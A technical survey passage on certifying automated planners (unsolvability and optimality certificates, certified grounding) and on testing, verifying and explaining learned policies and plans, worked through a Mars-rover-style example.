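An invariant provides one, as it did in the ACAS X proof. Here the condition needs three properties:

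- The initial state satisfies it.
- If a state satisfies it, so does every state that one action can lead to.
- No goal state satisfies it.

The first two properties mean that every reachable state satisfies the condition, and the third means that none of those states is a goal. A checker can test all three without repeating the planner's search.

For the rover restricted to the ridge, count the moves it still needs to collect the sample and get home:

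| Location | Moves needed without the sample | Moves needed with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 | 0 |
| Ridge | 3 | 1 |
| Crater | 2 | 2 |

The difference between the battery level and this number starts at 3 − 4 = −1. A move uses one unit of battery and reduces the moves needed by at most one, so it cannot raise the difference. Taking the sample changes neither number. The invariant is therefore "the difference is at most −1". At the goal no more moves are needed, so the difference must be at least 0, and the rover can never complete its mission along the ridge.

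This proof does not use the rule that the battery may reach 0 only at Base, so dropping the rule would not help. A fourth battery unit would help, because the difference would then start at 0. The steep route would also break the proof. With three units at Base, taking this route to Crater uses one unit but cuts the moves needed in the table from four to two, so the difference rises from −1 to 0. A checker would reject the certificate because this action does not preserve the invariant.

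An invariant may also include states that the system can't reach. The rover's invariant includes 12 of the 24 combinations of location, battery level and sample, although only five are reachable. Allowing extra states is useful because a condition that includes them is often much shorter than an exact description of the reachable states.

### The proof system of Eriksson, Röger and Helmert

Eriksson, Röger and Helmert turned this argument into a certificate format for planners in 2017. A certificate describes an inductive set, which is a set of states that no action can leave. The set must contain the initial state and no goal state. Every unsolvable task has such a certificate, because the set of all reachable states qualifies.

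That set may be far too large to list, so a planner describes it with a logical formula. Checking whether one arbitrary formula implies another can be as hard as SAT solving, so the certificates use restricted kinds of formula for which the necessary checks are fast. One is the binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one fact at each node and ends in "true" or "false". Another is the Horn formula, a conjunction of clauses in which each clause has at most one positive fact. A planner can also list partial states explicitly.

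The checker then needs only time polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate, but the certificate may still be huge. Deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and most researchers believe such problems are harder than SAT, so they do not expect any format to keep every certificate short.

Nicodemus points to another weakness of inductive certificates. Planners estimate distances with methods called heuristics, and different heuristics may need different kinds of formula. A planner that rules out some states with one heuristic and the rest with another can't always combine both arguments in one certificate.

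Eriksson, Röger and Helmert introduced a proof system in 2018 to allow such combinations. Its central idea is the dead state, which no plan passes through because the system either can't reach it or can't reach the goal from it. The planner supplies basic statements, such as "every state in this set is also in that one", and the checker confirms them by examining the formulas. New statements are then derived by fixed rules, and the checker only has to confirm that each step has the right form.

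For the rover, let S be the set of states with fewer battery units than moves needed. The proof runs:

1. The empty set is dead.
2. Every action applied in S leads to another state in S.
3. S contains no goal state.
4. By a rule called progression, S is therefore dead.
5. S contains the initial state, so that state is dead and the task has no plan.

The progression rule also allows actions to lead out of S, provided they lead to states that the proof has already shown to be dead. Suppose the rover could also drive into a sand trap. The proof can first show that the trapped states are dead because the rover can never get out. The battery argument then has to cover only the remaining states. Other rules work backwards from the goal and can show that every goal state is dead.

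Eriksson wrote a checker for this system in C++, and researchers have extended Fast Downward, a widely used planner, to produce the proofs. The C++ program could itself have bugs, so Nicodemus set out to write a second checker in Lean 4, a programming language and proof assistant, and prove it correct.

All of this concerns tasks that don't involve time. For temporal tasks, Nicodemus describes a translation by Wang and Abdulaziz into timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. They proved the translation correct in Isabelle/HOL, and a certified model checker can then determine whether a plan exists. But the method can't confirm the answers of existing planners, because they don't produce the certificates it requires.

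### Proving that no cheaper plan exists

A valid plan may still waste fuel, time or money. To show that a plan of cost B is optimal, a planner has to prove that no plan costs less than B.

One earlier method added the running cost to the state and then proved that the enlarged task had no plan costing less than B. Dold and colleagues consider this method generally infeasible because the enlarged task can have exponentially more facts and actions. Another method changed the rules about dead states into rules about minimum costs. It avoids this growth but works best with particular kinds of heuristic. Dold's team proposed a more general format, the lower-bound certificate.

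Its invariant is a condition on pairs (s, c), where s is a state and c is the cost of reaching it. The planner must prove three lemmas:

- Initial state lemma: the initial state with cost 0 satisfies the invariant.
- Inductivity lemma: if (s, c) satisfies the invariant, action a is applicable in s and the new cost is below B, then the next state with cost c + cost(a) also satisfies it.
- Goal lemma: if a goal state with cost c satisfies the invariant, then c is at least B.

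Suppose a plan cost less than B. Its first pair satisfies the invariant, and so does every later pair, including the one at the goal. The plan must then cost at least B by the goal lemma, which contradicts the assumption.

Suppose a rover with six battery units is still restricted to the ridge, and an optimal plan is one that uses the least battery. The plan that goes out and back uses 4 units. We can prove it optimal with the invariant "c plus the moves still needed is at least 4", where c is the battery used so far. At the start, this sum is 0 + 4. A move adds 1 to c and reduces the moves still needed by at most 1, and sampling changes neither, so the sum never decreases. At the goal no moves are needed, so c must be at least 4.

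A computer needs these lemmas in a precise language. Dold and colleagues chose pseudo-Boolean constraints, which have the form:

a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + … + aₙℓₙ ≥ A

Each ℓ is a true/false variable or its negation, counted as 1 if true and 0 if false, and the coefficients are whole numbers. The constraint x + y + z ≥ 3 requires three facts to be true at once, as a precondition might. If c₂, c₁ and c₀ are the binary digits of the cost, 4c₂ + 2c₁ + c₀ ≥ 4 means the cost is at least 4. This language is convenient for reasoning about costs because it supports arithmetic directly. A second set of variables describes the state and cost after an action, so constraints can relate them to the state and cost before it.

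The proofs use a few rules. One multiplies constraints by whole numbers and adds them, and another divides a constraint and rounds up. Suppose a proof has established x + y ≥ 1 and x + ȳ ≥ 1, where ȳ means "not y". Adding them gives 2x + y + ȳ ≥ 2. Exactly one of y and ȳ is true, so 2x ≥ 1. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives x ≥ 1, so x is true. A proof can also establish a constraint by assuming its opposite and following the values this forces until they contradict each other.

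The invariant may be complicated, so the planner builds it from a series of constraints. For each constraint, it introduces a new variable that is true exactly when the constraint holds, and later constraints can use that variable. The result resembles an electronic circuit, with the state and cost as inputs and a single output that is true exactly when the pair satisfies the invariant.

The full check has two stages. A validator such as VAL executes the plan and reports its cost. A second program confirms that the constraints encode the original task, then passes the three proofs to an existing proof checker such as VeriPB. If both stages succeed, the plan is optimal for that task.

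### How A* writes the proof

Most optimal planners use A* search. For each state, A* stores g, the lowest cost found so far for reaching it, and uses a heuristic to compute h, an estimate of the remaining cost that must never be too high. A* repeatedly moves the state with the lowest g + h from a list of open states to a list of closed states and generates its successors. When it removes a goal state of cost B from the open list, every state still on that list has g + h of at least B, so none of them can lead to a cheaper plan.

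The logging version records this argument as it runs. A pair (s, c) satisfies the final invariant in either of two cases. The search may have closed s at a cost no higher than c, or the heuristic may have shown that no goal with a total cost below B is reachable from s at cost c. The proof takes shape in this way:

1. When A* closes a state with cost g, it writes a definition of "this state, at cost g or more".
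2. For each action applicable in that state, it logs a proof that the next pair also satisfies the invariant. Either the search has closed the next state at the same or a lower cost, or the heuristic rules that state out.
3. When the search ends, the planner combines the closed states and the heuristic's results into one invariant and completes the three lemmas.

B is unknown until the search finishes, so the log contains placeholders that the planner fills in at the end.

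The heuristic must output a proof of its estimates. A pattern database, for example, stores the distance to the goal from every state in a smaller version of the task, which leaves out some of the facts. If the rover's planner ignores the battery, six combinations of location and sample remain, and their stored distances are the "moves needed" in the table above. A pattern database would therefore produce the invariant given for the six-unit rover. The proof that this invariant is inductive appears only once and covers every state that the search evaluates.

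Dold's team also covers hᵐᵃˣ, a heuristic calculated as if actions never made facts false and a set of facts were only as hard to achieve as its hardest member. Its values are recalculated for each state, so each state needs a new circuit and proof.

The checker relies on the proof rules and doesn't assume that A* or its heuristic is correct. If a faulty heuristic gave too high a value and A* stopped too early, some lemma would be false and the planner could not produce a valid proof of it, so the checker would not accept the result.

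### The cost of proof logging

Dold and colleagues calculate that logging multiplies the running time of A* by at most a constant, provided the same is true of the heuristic. They show that pattern databases meet this condition. With hᵐᵃˣ, the proof for one action can take time proportional to the number of facts in the task. Dold and colleagues derive these results mathematically and report no measured running times. As of January 2026, Nicodemus knew of no implementation of the method.

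The nearest measurements come from another optimisation problem, MaxSAT, in which a solver satisfies as many constraints as it can. *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025) reports the effect of adding VeriPB proof logging to the MaxCDCL solver. With logging on, the solver failed to finish six of the 701 problems it had finished without it. The median increase in running time was 19%, but a tenth of the problems took more than 4.61 times as long. Checking the proofs was a bigger obstacle. The researchers judged it too slow for practical use, although they had not tried to speed it up.

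These figures may not hold for planning. A* can close millions of states, and the log needs an entry for every action applicable in each of them, so the proof can be too large to store even if writing it slows the search by only a constant factor.

Experience in hardware verification is more encouraging. *A Comparison of Unsolvability Certificates in Planning and Model Checking* (Helmert and Schindler, 2026) describes a competition for hardware model checkers that first required certificates in 2024. Checking the certificates usually took only a fraction of the model checkers' running time, and it exposed 21 invalid ones. An invalid certificate leaves the model checker's answer unsupported, though the answer may still be correct.

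Helmert and Schindler also prove that any lower-bound certificate for a planning task can be converted into a certificate for an equivalent hardware circuit. The hardware format has extra features, such as new variables that record information about the path so far. They ask whether these features could help with planning techniques that researchers have not yet managed to certify. One such technique is partial-order reduction, in which a planner skips some orderings of actions because another ordering gives the same result.

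*Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) gives a machine-checked proof that the certificate format is sound, meaning that if a valid certificate exists for bound B, every plan costs at least B.

### From action schemas to concrete actions

The certificates above concern lists of concrete actions, but engineers rarely write such lists. In PDDL, they write action schemas with parameters, such as "move from x to y, reducing the battery from m to n". A program called a grounder replaces the parameters with actual objects.

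For the rover, x and y each have three possible values, and m and n each have four, so the schema has 144 combinations. Only nine describe a legal move along the ridge. Starting from Base with three units, the rover can only ever use three of those: Base to Ridge, then Ridge to Crater or back to Base. Large tasks may have millions of combinations, so grounders use complicated shortcuts to leave out useless ones, and those shortcuts may contain errors.

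VAL checks a plan against the original PDDL description, so if the grounder invents an impossible action and the planner uses it, VAL rejects the plan. Grounding errors are more dangerous for claims of unsolvability or optimality, because a missing action can make a false claim pass the check. Suppose the grounder omits the move from Crater to Ridge for the six-unit rover. The condition "the sample is not aboard, or the rover is at Crater" is then true at the start, every remaining action preserves it, and it is false at the goal. A checker would accept this as proof that no plan exists, which is correct for the grounded task, but the task the engineer wrote has a plan of cost 4.

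According to Nicodemus, the existing C++ checkers for unsolvability and optimality all have this gap, because they take their concrete actions from Fast Downward. The Isabelle/HOL plan validator includes a formally verified grounder, but it would probably be hard to integrate into Lean, according to Nicodemus.

Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Certifying Grounder*, present a way for the grounder to produce its own certificate. Their system, CertiFOX, works on general logical specifications, not PDDL action schemas. It takes a set of sentences containing "for every" and "there exists", a finite list of objects and some known facts. It outputs an equivalent formula without either phrase, ready for a SAT solver.

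A sentence might begin "for every pair of places x and y with a ridge road between them". The roads are already known, so the grounder writes out the rest of the sentence for the four directed pairs with a road and skips the other five. It can also replace a known fact with "true" or "false" and simplify the result, and it logs each step. An independent checker then uses the original sentences, the final formula and the log to confirm that every step follows an approved rule.

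Each rule preserves the solutions that agree with the known facts, so the grounder can neither lose nor add any. Van Caudenberg and colleagues argue this informally, without a formal proof for each rule. They report that checking takes at most a small constant multiple of the grounding time. The prototype accepts only sentences in a particular form, but users can rewrite other sentences to fit.

Planning also needs a proof about which states are reachable. Rules like those of CertiFOX could handle the reduction of the rover's 144 combinations to nine moves, since it requires only the map and the battery rules. Reducing the nine moves to three depends on which states the rover can reach. To certify that step, a planner's grounder would need an invariant to prove that no reachable state satisfies the preconditions of any omitted move.

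### Correct proofs about the wrong task

Even with certified grounding, each proof concerns the planning task as the engineer wrote it, and none of these tools checks whether that task describes the world. For example, classical planning cannot represent the 10% risk on the rover's steep route, so a proof about a classical plan would not account for that risk.

If the modeller forbids the steep route, the battery invariant proves that a rover with three units has no plan. If the modeller allows the route and ignores the risk, the plan that uses the least battery takes it both ways and uses two units. A validator would accept that plan, and a lower-bound certificate could prove it optimal, but on the real terrain it would strand the rover 19% of the time. Taking the steep route out and the ridge back would strand the rover only 10% of the time, but the planner would reject that plan because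 it uses three units.

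## Using planners to find faults in learned policies

For a rover that takes the steep route both ways, a planner that works with probabilities can calculate how much of the risk was avoidable and which decision caused it. Engineers can judge a learned policy in the same way. Such a policy is usually a neural network trained by trial and error in a simulator. A solver can check the network against a written property, but often nobody can write down the right action for every state. A planner can find faults without that information, because the policy is at fault if a better choice was available from the same state.

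### The gap between a policy and the best alternative

Steinmetz, Fišer and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, turn this idea into a definition. Let V^π(s) be the value of following policy π from state s, with V*(s) still the best achievable value. The policy has a fault at s if:

|V*(s) − V^π(s)| > 0

The tester chooses what the value measures. It can be the cost of the policy's plan, or 1 if the policy reaches the goal and 0 if it doesn't. It need not match the training objective. For example, developers may train a car's policy both to save time and to avoid crashes. They cannot expect it to find the fastest route every time, but they can still test whether it avoids every avoidable crash.

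Earlier testing methods searched for situations that end in failure. This is enough to find faults only if a well-designed system could always have prevented the failure. If another driver makes a crash unavoidable, the crash is not a fault in the car's policy, because the best achievable value, V*, is as low as the policy's value, V^π.

For the rover, let the value be the probability of returning to Base with the sample. The Bellman equation then gives the following values for the two decisions that matter, assuming that the rover acts as well as possible afterwards:

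| State | Steep route | Ridge |
|---|---|---|
| Crater, 2 units, sample aboard | 0.9 | 1 |
| Base, 3 units, no sample | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | At most 0.9 |

At Crater, two units are enough to go home along the ridge, which always succeeds, so V* is 1. From Base, the steep route reaches Crater with probability 0.9. Going out along the ridge would leave one unit at Crater, enough only for the steep route home, so the probability of success would be at most 0.9. It would be lower if the battery rule forbids a risky move with the last unit. The best policy therefore succeeds with probability 0.90.

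A policy that always takes the steep route succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so its gap at Base is 0.09. Its mistake is taking the steep route back from Crater, where the probability of success is 0.1 lower than by the ridge. The rover reaches Crater 90% of the time, so this mistake accounts for the whole gap (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). Taking the steep route out is correct, because it attains the maximum in the Bellman equation.

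Base counts as a fault even though the policy's action there is optimal. Steinmetz and colleagues accept this because a definition based on single decisions would miss some bad policies. Sampling uses none of the rover's resources, and the rover can repeat it with the sample already aboard. Suppose a policy keeps sampling at Crater forever. After each repetition, an optimal policy would still be certain to succeed, so the action attains the maximum of 1 and passes the Bellman test. Yet the rover never goes home, and V^π is 0. When a model allows such loops, passing the Bellman test does not prove that a policy is free of mistakes, although the test can still locate one.

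The rover task is small enough to calculate V* in every state. In large tasks nobody knows these values, and Steinmetz's team left it to later work to trace a fault to particular decisions.

### Generating states to test

Measuring V^π is easy when actions are deterministic, because the tester only has to run the policy. The hard parts are choosing states worth testing and deciding whether the policy could have done better from those states.

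Software testers often look for faults by fuzzing, which means changing a program's input at random. Steinmetz's team adapted this to policies. Their fuzzer builds a pool of states as follows:

1. It puts the task's initial state in the pool.
2. It picks a state from the pool and takes up to five random actions from it. It skips any action that leads to a state from which the heuristic hᵐᵃˣ proves the goal unreachable.
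3. At each step, it favours actions that lead to states from which the policy needs a long plan, since a long plan may be a sign of poor decisions. If the policy fails outright from one of these states, the fuzzer proposes that state for the pool.
4. It adds a proposed state only if the state contains a fact, or a pair of facts, that no other state in the pool contains.

The fuzzer stops at 200 states or after five hours. In Blocksworld, where a robot rearranges stacks of blocks, the preference for long plans in step 3 raised the share of states with an avoidable failure from 8.5% to 64.4%. The filter in step 4 had little effect on the number of faults but made them more varied.

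### Oracles that need only a better plan

An oracle decides whether an observed behaviour counts as a fault. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (2023) notes that deciding this for every state is as hard as optimal planning. Practical oracles therefore confirm some faults and miss others.

Steinmetz and colleagues prove that planning heuristics can't confirm a fault by themselves. Suppose the policy's plan costs 10 and a heuristic gives a lower bound of 6 on the cost of any plan. The best plan might still cost 10, in which case there is no fault. Finding a plan of cost 8 would confirm a fault, even if it isn't the best plan. Using such bounds to compare the state with another state doesn't help either. In general, an oracle built from bounds must find a plan that costs less than the policy's to confirm a fault.

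The team tested five oracles. One of them, Aras, is an existing program that takes the policy's plan and searches for a lower-cost one. Two others try every sequence of up to two actions and then hand control back to the policy. One reports a fault if this produces a lower-cost plan, and the other reports a fault if the policy fails from the original state but succeeds after the added actions.

The last two oracles work only in special cases. If a system can repair the effects of every action, every state in the pool has a plan, so any failure is avoidable. If each action also has an exact reverse, the system could retrace the fuzzer's steps to an earlier state and start from there. The policy has a fault if this route would have a lower total action cost than the one it takes now.

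### Faults in ten planning domains

The team tested ASNets, a kind of neural network that learns one policy for all the tasks in a domain. Two of the policies came from the ASNets developers, and the team trained eight more on domains from planning competitions. It ran the fuzzer only on tasks that the policy could solve from the initial state.

| Domain | Tasks solved by the policy | Generated states with an avoidable failure | Solved states with a cheaper plan |
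|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 24 of 30 | 64.4% | 56.5% |
| MatchingBlocksworld | 6 of 51 | 1.1% | 60.0% |
| Floortile | 14 of 20 | 4.6% | 49.0% |
| Gripper | 35 of 35 | 0% | 90.2% |
| Satellite | 16 of 20 | 85.7% | 74.9% |
| Scanalyzer | 50 of 50 | 28.5% | 16.3% |
| Spanner | 40 of 40 | 0% | 0% |
| Storage | 7 of 30 | 44.5% | 23.4% |
| Transport | 24 of 60 | 50.9% | 48.8% |
| VisitAll | 21 of 79 | 86.9% | 23.1% |

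The Scanalyzer policy solved every ordinary task, but it failed from more than a quarter of the states the fuzzer generated, even though it could have reached the goal from them. In Gripper, the policy always reached the goal but nearly always took more moves than necessary. Spanner has no faults in the last column because every plan in that domain is optimal.

In MatchingBlocksworld, the policy failed from about 131 of the 139 states in an average pool, but only about 1% of those failures were avoidable. Testers need to separate avoidable failures from the rest, because counting every failure as a fault would hold the policy responsible for failures it could not have avoided.

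The fuzzer searched for states where the policy does badly and reached them through random actions that the policy might never take, so the percentages aren't failure rates for normal use. A fault in a state that the policy wouldn't reach on its own matters only if a disturbance or an unusual starting point could put the system there.

The figures for avoidable failures are complete for the generated states, because the team had or built a perfect oracle for identifying them in each domain. The figures for better plans are lower bounds, because optimal planning was infeasible on most of the tasks. The general lookahead oracle, which doesn't rely on domain-specific features, found 98% of the avoidable failures in Transport, 65% in Blocksworld and only 20% in VisitAll. Testing took hours to produce useful results, partly because an ASNet typically needed at least 0.2 seconds for each decision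 and a run often had hundreds of steps.

### Easier states must not do worse

Some oracles don't need a planner. Software testers who don't know a program's correct output can use metamorphic testing, which compares the outputs for two related inputs. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) applies this to policies by comparing a state s with an easier state t. On a motorway, t might be the same situation with one fewer car. Any actions that avoid a crash from s also avoid one from t, so a policy that crashes only from t must have made a mistake.

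The argument also works with probabilities. Let F(s) be the probability that the policy fails from s, and F*(s) the lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve. Because t is easier than s:

F*(t) ≤ F*(s) ≤ F(s)

If the policy does worse in the easier state, so that F(s) < F(t), then F*(t) is also below F(t), and the policy has a fault at t. The tester needs only a simulator and never has to calculate F*.

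The method misses faults that make a policy do equally badly in both states. A rover with four battery units has an easier task than one with three, because it could go both ways along the ridge without risk. But the policy that always takes the steep route fails 19% of the time in both cases.

Estimating F takes many runs. A quicker version of the oracle runs the policy only once from each state, using the same random seed so that, for example, other cars enter and leave the road in the same way. This can occasionally count a good decision as a fault, because an action that fails under one seed may be the best choice on average.

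Eniser's team tested policies for three simulated tasks: driving a car in motorway traffic, setting a lander down on its legs, and walking a two-legged robot over rough ground. To make a state easier, the oracle removed a car ahead, lowered the ground beneath the lander or smoothed the robot's terrain. The changes had to be small, because even a poor policy will usually succeed once the task is trivial, and a much harder state will usually make a good policy fail.

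The researchers ran each experiment eight times, for 24 hours each time. The motorway task was small enough for them to also build a perfect oracle, which found 588.7 faults on average. The metamorphic oracle found 553.2 of these, or 94%. With a single seed per state, the perfect oracle found 79.8 faults and the metamorphic oracle found 71.2. A simpler oracle, based on the rule that a policy shouldn't change its decision when the task becomes easier, found 40.3.

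On the lander, the single-seed oracle found an average of 59.1 faults, and 98% of them were confirmed when the researchers repeated the runs with other seeds. A search showed that at least half of the lander's failures were unavoidable, so here too simply counting crashes would have been misleading. The oracle found 13.3 faults in the walking robot's policy. In each task, the researchers found many more faults when they also made easier versions of the states in which the policy had succeeded.

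A person had to invent each method of making a state easier. The 2023 paper on automatic oracles instead derives these methods from the planning task, using simulation relations. One state simulates another if it can match every action available in the other, and the same holds for the resulting states. *Detecting Non-Optimal Decisions of Embodied Agents via Diversity-Guided Metamorphic Testing* (2025) applies metamorphic testing to embodied agents, which act through a physical or simulated body. Oracle design is still an open problem, and Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann call it a major challenge in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (2026).

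### Excluding unsafe behaviour by predicate abstraction

Fuzzing cannot prove that a policy has no faults left. Model checking could prove this for a particular kind of failure, but there are usually too many states to search one by one. *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022) groups states together and searches the groups instead.

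The engineer supplies the policy, a formal model of the task, a condition for the starting states and a condition for unsafe ones. The method also needs a list of predicates, which are simple statements about a state, such as x ≥ y. States in which the same predicates are true form one group. The tool starts with the groups that contain starting states and works out which groups the policy can reach from them. If the policy cannot reach any group containing an unsafe state, it is safe.

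For each possible step from group A to group B, an SMT solver looks for at least one state in A in which the policy chooses an action that leads to B. In an example from the 2022 paper, x and y are whole numbers from 0 to 5, the only predicate is x ≥ y, and an action reduces x by 1. To find out whether the action can lead from "x ≥ y" to "x < y", the solver receives these constraints:

x ≥ y, x′ = x − 1, x′ < y

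The constraints hold for x = y = 1, so the step is possible. The tool then adds the network's calculations and requires the action's output to be higher than every other action's. If the network chooses this action only when x is greater than y, the constraints contradict each other and the step is no longer possible. The solver handles only one network decision at a time, while a method that searches for whole unsafe runs needs a copy of the network for every step.

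Grouping states can cause false alarms. The policy may enter a group in one state but be able to leave it only from another, so a path through the groups may not match any real run.

General-purpose SMT solving was far too slow. The researchers made the method practical by first treating integer variables as continuous, which let them use Marabou, the successor to Reluplex. If Marabou returned a fraction such as x = 2.5, the tool tried x ≤ 2 and x ≥ 3 separately. With this change, checking a policy took less time on some tasks than checking the same model with every action allowed, because a fixed policy reaches fewer states.

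### Finding the predicates automatically

In the first study, the researchers chose the predicates by hand, and their choice largely determined whether the method worked. Too few predicates made each group so large that the solver struggled, while too many created too many groups. *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) automated the choice of predicates.

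Their tool starts with no predicates. When it finds a path through the groups to an unsafe state, it looks for a real sequence of states that follows the same actions. If none exists, it adds predicates that rule out the path. If one exists, the tool runs the policy on it. The policy is unsafe if it chooses every action on the path. If it chooses a different action in some state, the tool finds another state in the same group where the policy chooses the required action, and adds a predicate that separates the two states. The researchers prove that repeating this process always leads to an answer, although it may take too long to be useful.

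The tests covered 27 policies, with a limit of 12 hours each. A policy was unsafe if it could put too many blocks on the table, move tiles into forbidden positions or drive an overloaded truck across a bridge.

| Task | Proved safe | Found unsafe | Undecided after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four blocks | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Six blocks | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Eight blocks | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Sliding tiles | 2 | 2 | 2 |
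| Truck and bridge | 0 | 3 | 0 |

NuXmv, a leading general-purpose model checker, did not prove any of the policies safe. It was more competitive at finding unsafe runs and beat the new tool in three of the six cases. All six runs were at most four steps long.

These are small problems. Each network had two hidden layers of 16, 32 or 64 units. The quickest proof, for four blocks, took under 10 seconds, but the only proof for eight blocks took about eight hours. The tool usually reached its limit at around 80 predicates. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) adds that the method requires access to the network's internals and a formal model of the task, and that most of its speed-ups work only for ReLU networks. *Policy-Specific Abstraction Predicate Selection in Neural Policy Safety Verification* (Vinzent, Wu and colleagues, 2023) continued the work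 on choosing predicates.

Safety in this sense is also different from the absence of faults. The method lets a policy choose an action that isn't possible in the current state, and the run then stops. A policy that gets stuck immediately therefore counts as safe, even though it never reaches its goal. An unsafe policy, on the other hand, may have had no better option. The 2022 study left slippery roads out of its racing task because if every action fails, the car will crash whatever the policy does.

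Both studies assume the worst case wherever chance is involved, so an outcome counts however unlikely it is. If being stranded is unsafe, this method rejects both the rover's best policy and the one that always takes the steep route. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a way to keep some of the probabilities for policies that choose their actions at random. For each group of states, a solver calculates the lowest and highest probability that the policy selects each action. The analysis then follows the groups for a fixed number of steps.

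### Letting the planner decide instead

A planner that can judge a policy may still be too slow to replace it. Steinmetz and colleagues say that testing is for tasks where planning is infeasible, which is also where a learned policy is most useful. A planner that needs an hour for each state could check a pool of 200 states in just over a week, but it couldn't steer a car. The policy can act faster because it only has to evaluate a network.

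The oracles are also much weaker than a planner that could replace the policy. Aras needs the policy's plan as a starting point, and the lookahead oracles use the policy to complete their own plans. The metamorphic oracle can show that a crash was avoidable without finding a way to avoid it.

This reply is convincing in principle, but it makes a test that finds no faults weaker evidence that the policy is sound. An oracle that needs little enough computation to run on tasks planners cannot solve will miss faults, and nobody can measure how many it misses on those tasks. The experiments also provide little evidence from such tasks. Most of the ten domains come from planning competitions, and the motorway task was simple enough for a perfect oracle. Where a planner is fast enough to choose actions in time, developers have good reason to use it directly.

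Even a slow planner can improve a policy before deployment. Both 2022 testing papers suggest returning the faulty states to training so that the network learns from them. Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025) pursue this use of testing for reinforcement learning in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*.

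## Explaining a plan by planning its alternatives

A planner exposes a fault in a policy by finding a better plan from the same state. It can answer a person's questions about a plan in a similar way. Someone who asks why the rover took the steep route to Crater is probably wondering why it didn't take the ridge, and the planner can work out what would have happened if it had.

In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 people plans from three scenarios to find out what they would ask about them. The participants asked 168 questions, 157 of them "why" questions. About 90% of all the questions were contrastive, meaning that people asked why the plan did one thing rather than another, though they often didn't state the alternative. The most common kind of question, asked 75 times, was why an action was in the plan at all.

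These participants already knew the rules of each scenario. The team cites an earlier study in which people assessed a program playing StarCraft, a game that hides much of what is happening. Over 70% of the questions they asked were "what" questions.

### From a question to a second plan

Krarup and colleagues built a program that answers contrastive questions with an ordinary planner:

1. The user chooses a question, such as "why is action A not in the plan?"
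2. The program turns the question into a constraint, here "the plan must include A", and adds it to the planning task.
3. The planner solves the constrained task.
4. The plan validator VAL checks the new plan against the original task.
5. The program shows both plans side by side and highlights the differences. The user can then ask another question about either plan.

The planner needs no changes, because the program writes the constraint in the planner's input language. To force action A into the plan, the program adds a fact, "A has been done", which A makes true and the goal requires. To ban A, it adds the fact "A has not been done", which starts out true. A deletes this fact, and the goal requires it.

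In the team's warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry have to store two pallets. The original plan takes 20 minutes, and Jerry carries both pallets. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since Tom drives past it early on. The constrained plan, in which Tom does load it, takes 23.5 minutes because Tom must set up the destination shelf before collecting the pallet, and Jerry has to wait until Tom is out of the way.

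A planner can also satisfy a constraint without explaining anything to the user. For the question of why Tom did not set up shelf 4, the new plan had Tom set up the shelf, but nobody used it and the rest of the plan stayed much the same. A stricter constraint, which required the action to contribute to a goal, produced a plan that took 29 minutes.

Now suppose the rover with three battery units plans to take the steep route to Crater and the ridge home. An operator asks, "Why not the steep route home as well?" The alternative saves one battery unit but lowers the chance of success from 90% to 81%. (A planner that handles probabilities would have to make this comparison. The planners in the study did not.)

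The question "Why not the ridge both ways?" is harder to answer because the constrained task has no plan to compare with the original. A planner could supply a certificate that no plan exists, but Krarup's team finds such certificates unsatisfying as explanations and leaves these cases to future work. The team points to a 2010 method by Göbelbecker and colleagues that looks for "excuses", which are changes to the task that would make it solvable. For the rover, the planner can raise the initial charge and try again until it finds a plan. It can then report to the operator that three units are too few for the ridge and four would be enough.

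Users also have to wait for the second plan. The team generated 840 constrained tasks from random questions, and for each original task the median extra planning time was under four seconds. In 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit of three or six minutes. A user who gets no answer can't tell whether the alternative is impossible or only hard to find.

### Correcting the user's model

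Sometimes a plan looks wrong because the user is mistaken about the task. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's beliefs. The planner uses its own model, Mᴿ, and the user's model, Mᴴ. Each model M corresponds to a set Γ(M) of small statements, such as "the battery starts at 3" or "moving requires a tucked arm". Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if π fails in M, and let C*(M) be the cost of the best plan in M.

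The planner has a plan π that is optimal in its own model, so C(π, Mᴿ) = C*(Mᴿ), but π does not look optimal in Mᴴ. Each correction either adds a statement from the planner's model to the user's or removes one that the planner's model does not contain. Together the corrections produce an updated model M′. The explanation is complete if:

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

A minimally complete explanation makes π optimal in the updated model with the fewest corrections. In symbols, it minimises |Γ(M′) Δ Γ(Mᴴ)|, where Δ stands for the statements that appear in one set but not the other. A follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018), notes that requiring optimality makes the explanation contrastive. If no plan in the updated model has a lower cost than π, the corrections have ruled out every lower-cost alternative the user might have had in mind.

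To apply this to the rover, we treat both routes as certain and represent the danger as a cost of 1 for each ridge move and 10 for each steep move. The rover's plan takes the steep route out and the ridge home, for a total cost of 12. The user knows that the rover starts with three units of charge and can't move on an empty battery, but doesn't know that driving drains the battery or that a rule lets it reach 0 only at Base.

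| Corrections to the user's model | Best plan in the updated model | Cost | Does the rover's plan look optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ridge both ways | 4 | No |
| The battery may reach 0 only at Base | Ridge both ways | 4 | No |
| Each move uses one unit | Steep one way, ridge the other | 12 | Yes |
| Both | Steep one way, ridge the other | 12 | Yes |

The minimally complete explanation is therefore "each move uses one unit".

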